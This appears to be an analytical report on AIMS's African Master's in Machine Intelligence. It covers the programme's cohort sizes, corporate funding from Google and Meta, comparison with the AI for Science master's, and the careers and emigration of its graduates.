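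Cissé chose Kigali because Rwanda wanted to become a hub for innovation, and he planned from the start to expand to other countries. AIMS Ghana's *African Master’s in Machine Learning* dates the launch in Ghana to 2019. In February 2020, Opportunity Desk's *African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) Masters for Machine Intelligence Program 2020/2021* (2020) advertised places in Rwanda and Ghana for the next year, but the next cohort began in January 2021 in Mbour, Senegal. The pandemic may have contributed to the delay and the change of country, but AIMS's announcements don't give a reason.

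The missing 2023 figure may have been very low. AIMS Senegal's report charts the nationalities of all the AMMI students the centre had hosted, and the percentages fit a total of 81 students. (Sudan had the most, with 17 students, or 21 per cent.) The 2021 and 2022 cohorts account for 74 of the 81, so either the next intake had only about seven students or the centre counted some people inconsistently.

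AMMI has probably produced about 190 graduates, plus any from 2023. It does not publish a total, so this estimate combines the cohorts of known size, which total about 212 admitted students, with the 91 per cent graduation rate that AMMI reports.

Its home page also gives the share of women as 47 per cent, but women made up about 37 per cent of the first two cohorts and AIMS Senegal's 81 students combined. The 47 per cent may describe a single recent intake.

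AMMI shrank by about four-fifths from its peak. The first drop is easy to understand because the 77 students in 2019–20 were split between two campuses, with about 38 on each, and the first cohort in Senegal had 39. The later drop from 35 to 15 is more worrying, and AIMS appears never to have explained it publicly. Google and Meta (formerly Facebook) both laid off thousands of staff in late 2022 and early 2023, so funding may have been cut, or the smaller classes may have been deliberate.

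### Who runs it and who pays?

Cissé is probably still AMMI's director. AMMI's *About* lists him as founder and director and Teta Bahunde as programme manager, but it also still lists him as head of Google's Accra lab, a job he left years ago. The World Bank's profile is better evidence because it also names him as AMMI's director and dates from after he founded Kera. He now runs a growing company, which must leave him less time for AMMI than he had in 2018, although he had a full-time job then too.

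AMMI's funding is harder to establish. Besides Google and Facebook, AIMS Senegal names AIMS's central organisation as a funder in its report. Brand Spur reported that when Google signed its 2022 research agreement with AIMS, Yossi Matias, then a Google vice-president, said the company was happy to continue funding AMMI. Google has not said how much it gives.

The evidence that Meta still funds AMMI is weaker. The call for the cohort that started in January 2024 described AMMI as a partnership with Facebook and Google, according to Platform Africa's *AIMS Invites Applications for the African Master's in Machine Intelligence (AMMI) Program*. AMMI's home page also still carries both names. But Facebook changed its name to Meta in 2021, so this wording may be old and does not show that Meta still pays.

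AIMS listed AMMI as a specialised master's in Senegal in its 2026 recruitment guide, so the programme was open to applicants that year. AMMI's own admissions page still gives a closing date of 30 November 2024, so AIMS Senegal is a better source for current dates.

### The other AI master's at AIMS

AIMS South Africa, near Cape Town, has run a second AI degree, the AI for Science master's, since September 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, pays for 40 students a year. The donation covers scholarships, equipment and computing, according to AIMS South Africa. DeepMind's researchers and engineers also mentor the students.

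AMMI and AI for Science are both residential, last about a year and recruit across Africa, and AIMS South Africa's *Courses offered in 2025/6* shows the same pattern of three-week courses. AMMI trains machine-learning researchers, while AI for Science teaches people to use machine learning in cosmology, epidemiology and ecology, partly because a giant radio telescope and leading centres for tracking epidemics are nearby. People can apply to both at once, but AMMI is the better fit for someone who mainly wants to invent new learning methods.

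AI for Science now offers well over twice as many places as AMMI has recently filled. Its funding is also much clearer than AMMI's. The original donation covers 40 scholars a year for four years, or 160 in all. The September 2026 intake was the fourth, so the donation does not cover anyone who starts in 2027.

### Does it matter that so few donors pay?

The companies might shape what students learn. According to AIMS Senegal's report, most of AMMI's lecturers are senior researchers at large companies such as Google and Facebook. For the first few years, AMMI's director was also a Google manager. AMMI said in 2018 that short visits by lecturers would give students expertise "without undue influence on their research choices". Short visits limit the influence of any one lecturer, but they do little to limit the influence of a company that sends several.

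Still, the 2019–20 syllabus shows hardly any sign of a corporate agenda, and most of it could have come from a good European university. Students learned Facebook's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow, but so did nearly everyone else in the field, and the cloud-computing lessons included Amazon and Microsoft.

The bigger risk is losing funding. AMMI charges no fees, so it has no other income if a donor leaves. Having two donors helps less than it might, because both are American technology companies that tend to cut spending at the same time. If Meta has stopped paying, both of AIMS's specialised AI degrees depend heavily on Google.

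AIMS could charge fees, as its Senegal centre does for its work-based master's, but fees would exclude many of the students AMMI was meant for. Finding another donor looks more promising, because the sums are fairly small. Facebook's $4 million comes to about $22,000 for each of the 182 students admitted up to 2022. If Google gave the same amount, the total would be about $44,000 per student, and a cohort of 15 would cost under $700,000 a year. AIMS Senegal already has other backers, including the Senegalese government, Germany's research ministry and the Mastercard Foundation, and any of them could probably afford a share.

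Google is also paying to train lecturers at existing universities. In November 2026, a programme funded by its charitable arm began work with lecturers from five South African universities (Whitehead, 2026, *Google-Backed AI Research Programme Reaches South African Universities*). Those lecturers already have permanent jobs, so they can keep teaching AI if Google stops funding the programme. AMMI, by contrast, has to pay for new scholarships and visits every year.

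At AMMI's launch in 2018, Cissé said it was his "secret dream" that alumni would teach every course within five years, AIMS reported. That was never realistic, since someone who graduated in 2019 and went straight into a doctorate would barely have finished it by 2023. Alumni now work as tutors, but visiting researchers still teach many of the main courses.

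## What have AMMI's graduates done in African AI research and policy?

AIMS has published very little about what becomes of AMMI's graduates. Nakiyingi reports in *African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS)* that 81 per cent of them had moved into employment as of December 2022, compared with 74 per cent of graduates from AIMS's work-based master's and 59 per cent from its standard one.

The comparison probably overstates AMMI's advantage. Many of its students already have a master's from AIMS when they arrive, so employers would expect more of them anyway. Some graduates of the standard degree have no job because they went on to further study, in some cases at AMMI. Nakiyingi, who works for AIMS, also doesn't say how many graduates AIMS reached or whether a paid doctoral post counts as a job.

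Even the number of graduates is uncertain. AIMS's *The Timely Launch of the African Master’s in Machine Intelligence (AMMI)* (2021) puts it at "close to 200" in August 2021. That cannot be right, because AMMI had admitted only about 147 students by then and 39 of them were still in class. The "over 100" in Brandspur's *AIMS partners with Google to pursue joint research interests* (2022) fits the cohort sizes much better, as does a total of about 190 today.

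AIMS does not appear to have published how many of AMMI's graduates are in doctoral study, industry, teaching or government, or how many live in Africa. Across its whole network, AIMS (2026) counts over 4,100 alumni, of whom 74 per cent have stayed in Africa and more than 1,000 have finished or started a doctorate. But AMMI supplied fewer than 5 per cent of those alumni, so the 74 per cent figure is compatible with almost any rate for AMMI. It could result if every AMMI graduate had left Africa and about 78 per cent of the other alumni had stayed, or if every AMMI graduate had stayed and about 73 per cent of the others had.

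The remaining evidence comes from individual careers. These show what some graduates have done, but they are not a representative sample because researchers are much more likely than other graduates to have a public profile.

### From the first cohort to Toronto and Accra

After teaching the first cohort, Richard Zemel offered six of its students research internships at the Vector Institute in Toronto. Gormely names five who went: Irene Kameni, Kobby Panford-Quainoo, Ines Birimahire, Fadel Thior and Aisha Alaagib.

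Thior, from Senegal, started out building a question-answering chatbot with two friends when none of the three had any experience of AI. At Vector he worked with Anna Goldenberg, and he had a second internship lined up at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. He wanted more experience abroad before he went home, and both he and Alaagib hoped to help train others in Africa. Another AMMI graduate, Mustafa Alghali, interned at Mila. According to Mila, he worked on using generative models for humanitarian problems, and his supervisors included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

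Alaagib came to AMMI from mathematics in Sudan, with an interest in cryptography. At Vector she worked with Sanja Fidler on models that learn from several kinds of data at once, such as pictures and text. She had also co-written a paper accepted by NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. She planned to return to AIMS as a tutor and researcher. OWSD's *Aisha Alaagib*, a profile from an organisation for women in science, places her in Accra after her degree, which fits that plan, but does not name her employer.

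She has since moved again, and GIM International's *Aisha Alaagib* describes her as an applied researcher in Saudi Arabia whose work includes evaluating language models and who remains active in the African AI community.

Abigail Annkah's career is the clearest example of AMMI working as its founders intended. In Google's *How Abigail Annkah is using AI to improve maps in Africa*, she recalls studying statistics at the University of Ghana and first learning about machine learning at AMMI. Her thesis was on segmenting biochemical images, which means labelling each pixel by what it shows. It was probably the project on *Listeria*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, that she lists among her earlier research.

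At Google's Accra lab, she used the same technique on satellite images. She spent nearly all of her two-year residency on Open Buildings, and Google then hired her as a research software engineer. In 2023 she gave a keynote on the work at a workshop of ICLR, another leading conference.

Google Research's *Abigail Annkah* page also lists a paper on farm boundaries in India. Small farmers' fields change shape from season to season, and buying sharp satellite images that often costs too much. Annkah and her co-authors gave their model one sharp but outdated image and a series of recent, blurrier free ones. The old image supplies fine detail and the new ones show what has changed, so the model can draw current boundaries more sharply than it could from the free images alone. Human annotators then checked the results.

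Matias wrote in 2022 that other AMMI graduates had joined the Accra lab, but gave no number. The residency is now closed, so newer graduates cannot follow quite the same path.

### African languages

Salomey Osei and Salomon Kabongo both took AMMI in Ghana in 2019–20 and both became involved in language technology.

Osei's thesis was about machine learning in finance. While working on it, she joined Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers who work on African languages, and led a team at Ghana NLP, a similar group for Ghanaian languages, according to AIMS Cameroon's *Salomey Osei*. Her team worked on unsupervised methods, which learn from unlabelled text and are useful for languages with a fair amount of writing but few translations or annotations.

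Kabongo needed almost six years to finish a bachelor's degree in Lubumbashi, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, largely because visiting professors were hard to get. He told this story in AIMS's *#AlumoftheWeek* (2021), when he was a doctoral student in Hannover, Germany.

His most distinctive contribution is a dataset for translating spoken English into Lingala, a major language of the two Congos. Kabongo, Marivate and Kamper (2022) present it in *LiSTra Automatic Speech Translation*. The traditional approach to speech translation uses two programs, one to transcribe the speech and another to translate the text. If the first transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the second will translate the wrong number. A single model can avoid this error by translating the speech directly, but it needs recordings matched with translations, and such data hardly exist for most African languages.

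Osei and Kabongo also co-wrote *IrokoBench* (Adelani, Ojo and colleagues, 2025) with 25 others. It is a set of tests for large language models in African languages. People translated questions from existing English tests into 17 languages, so researchers can compare a model's answers to the same question in, say, English and Wolof. The questions cover mathematics, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. The models did much worse in the African languages than in English or French. Some improved when a program translated the questions into English first, which suggests they could often do the reasoning but had trouble with the language.

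The tested models are at least two years old, so the scores are out of date, but developers can still run the tests on any new model. The work has so many authors that it is hard to know how much Osei or Kabongo contributed.

Neither doctorate is mainly about African languages. The University of Deusto's *Salomey Osei* describes her, as of 2025, as a doctoral student in Spain working on automatic machine learning for transport, with a European Union fellowship. Kabongo describes himself as a doctoral candidate and research assistant in Hannover. His projects there include software that reads AI papers and extracts "leaderboards", which are records of which method achieved which score on which test. The best version has an F1 score above 90 per cent, accurate enough that it could save researchers a lot of reading. F1 is high only when the software finds most of the real results and most of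 its findings are correct.

### Poverty maps, plants and football

Amna Elmustafa studied engineering in Khartoum and then took AMMI in Senegal. In her thesis she asked whether models that estimate wealth from satellite images are biased towards cities, according to the King Center on Global Development's *Amna Ahmed El Mustafa*. She was then a research fellow at the centre, part of Stanford University, from 2022 to 2024.

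A model of this kind can look accurate but be of little use in the countryside. Cities are usually richer than villages and look very different from above, so a model that does little more than tell the two apart will get a good overall score. It may still fail to tell a poor village from a very poor one, which would matter to a government that used the map to decide which villages should receive aid, as Togo did with emergency cash payments in 2020.

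Prince Mensah, from a more recent cohort, worked in Kigali from December 2024 to April 2025 as a research fellow at InstaDeep, an AI company founded in Tunisia. According to Mensah's CV, the project used "physics-informed" deep learning to estimate the properties of vegetation from satellite images. A network estimates from an image, for instance, how much leaf covers the ground. A physical model of how leaves reflect light then calculates what the satellite would have recorded if that estimate were right. Training the network reduces the difference between this calculation and the real image, so fewer people have to measure plants by hand. The CV gives no results.

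Emmanuel Owusu Ahenkan became an engineer at the technology company ParallelScore, where he works on computer vision for football. He credits AMMI with making the job possible, according to AIMS Ghana's *Emmanuel Owusu Ahenkan*. Khadija Iddrisu started a doctorate at Dublin City University before finishing AMMI, AIMS reports.

### Policy

There is very little evidence that AMMI graduates have shaped AI policy. None of the graduates above lists a post in a ministry, a regulator or the African Union, and none lists work on a national AI strategy.

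The closest example to public AI policy work is that of Stephen Kiilu, a Kenyan-trained statistician who joined AMMI in 2022. From September 2022 to April 2023, Kiilu advised the iSpace Foundation, a private foundation in Accra, and wrote policies to support its climate plan.

Some graduates have organised other researchers. Osei helped run the Accra chapter of Women in Machine Learning and Data Science (WiMLDS), and WiMLDS's *About the Khartoum team* lists Alaagib in the Khartoum chapter. Such groups can bring more women into the field, and a government might consult them, but running one is not policymaking.

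Neil Turok expected some graduates to go into government, but it may be too early. The first cohort finished in 2019, and people rarely run a regulator in their early thirties. Government is also not among the five fields AIMS alumni as a whole enter most often, which are university teaching, information technology, academic research, finance and health. Someone with AMMI's training can probably earn far more in a technology company than in a ministry.

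### Does AMMI send talent abroad?

A free degree taught by visitors from leading foreign laboratories could turn into a recruitment service for those laboratories. In GSMA's *AI Talent in Africa*, the trade body for mobile phone operators warns that emigration to Europe and the Gulf "is hollowing out senior expertise". Several AMMI careers fit the pattern:

| Graduate | Latest known position | Country |
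|---|---|---|
| Abigail Annkah | Engineer, Google | Ghana |
| Jérémie Mabiala | Tutor, AIMS Senegal (2025) | Senegal |
| Prince Mensah | Research fellow, InstaDeep (to April 2025) | Rwanda |
| Aisha Alaagib | Applied researcher | Saudi Arabia |
| Salomey Osei | Doctoral student, University of Deusto (2025) | Spain |
| Salomon Kabongo | Doctoral candidate, Leibniz University Hannover | Germany |
| Khadija Iddrisu | Doctoral student, Dublin City University | Ireland |
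| Amna Elmustafa | Research fellow, Stanford (to 2024) | United States |

Five of the eight were last known to be outside Africa. I would not generalize from that proportion, because European universities give their doctoral students a web page, while a graduate who writes software for a bank in Nairobi may leave no public trace. GSMA's warning is about African AI workers in general and does not cover how many AMMI graduates have left or whether they left because of AMMI.

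AMMI probably makes it easier for its students to leave Africa. Zemel told Gormely that Africans find it very difficult to get into the pipeline for graduate study, and he wanted Canadian universities to offer regular internships to help. If AMMI solves that problem for its students, some who would otherwise have stayed at home will go to Canada. AIMS doesn't regard this as a failure. AIMS Senegal writes that graduates will join or create the best laboratories "in Africa and beyond". But their leaving is harder to reconcile with Cissé's conviction that world-class research must happen in Africa.

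Sudan, the largest source of AMMI's students in Senegal, has been at war since April 2023, so it would be cruel for a scholarship to require Sudanese students to return home.

Some AMMI graduates, such as Mabiala, stay on or return to teach, but tutoring posts are few and temporary. Alaagib apparently returned to Africa for a while and then left again. AMMI also reports that its alumni have mentored 669 students, or about 3.5 per graduate, compared with the two that scholarship holders are asked to mentor. Mentoring is a real benefit, and graduates can do it from anywhere.

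Others contribute from a distance, as Osei and Kabongo did with *IrokoBench*. Kabongo's two co-authors on the Lingala dataset both work at South African universities. GSMA seems to expect this arrangement to be normal, since it aims to "reconnect" a quarter of African AI professionals abroad by 2035, partly through remote work, rather than bring them all home. The weakness is that somebody else pays their salaries. Osei's fellowship is for transport research, so she has to divide her time between that and her work on Ghanaian languages.

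Cissé says that graduates join African companies. He told IFC in 2024 that many had "made their way back to Kera" and that they want to build things their own families will use. As Kera's chief executive and AMMI's director, he is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in both looking successful. He gave no number, so "many" could mean five people or thirty. Thirty would be about a sixth of AMMI's graduates and would make Kera one of their most important employers.

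Graduates who want a doctorate are the hardest to keep in Africa, because few African universities have enough senior machine-learning researchers to supervise one. AIMS now trains some doctoral students itself, including in data science at its research centre in Kigali. Since 2022, its master's graduates have also been able to apply for a funded nine-month research visit to Germany, according to the University of Tübingen's *AIMS*. Such a visit lets them work with a strong research group without moving away for four or five years, although good visitors may well be offered the chance to stay.
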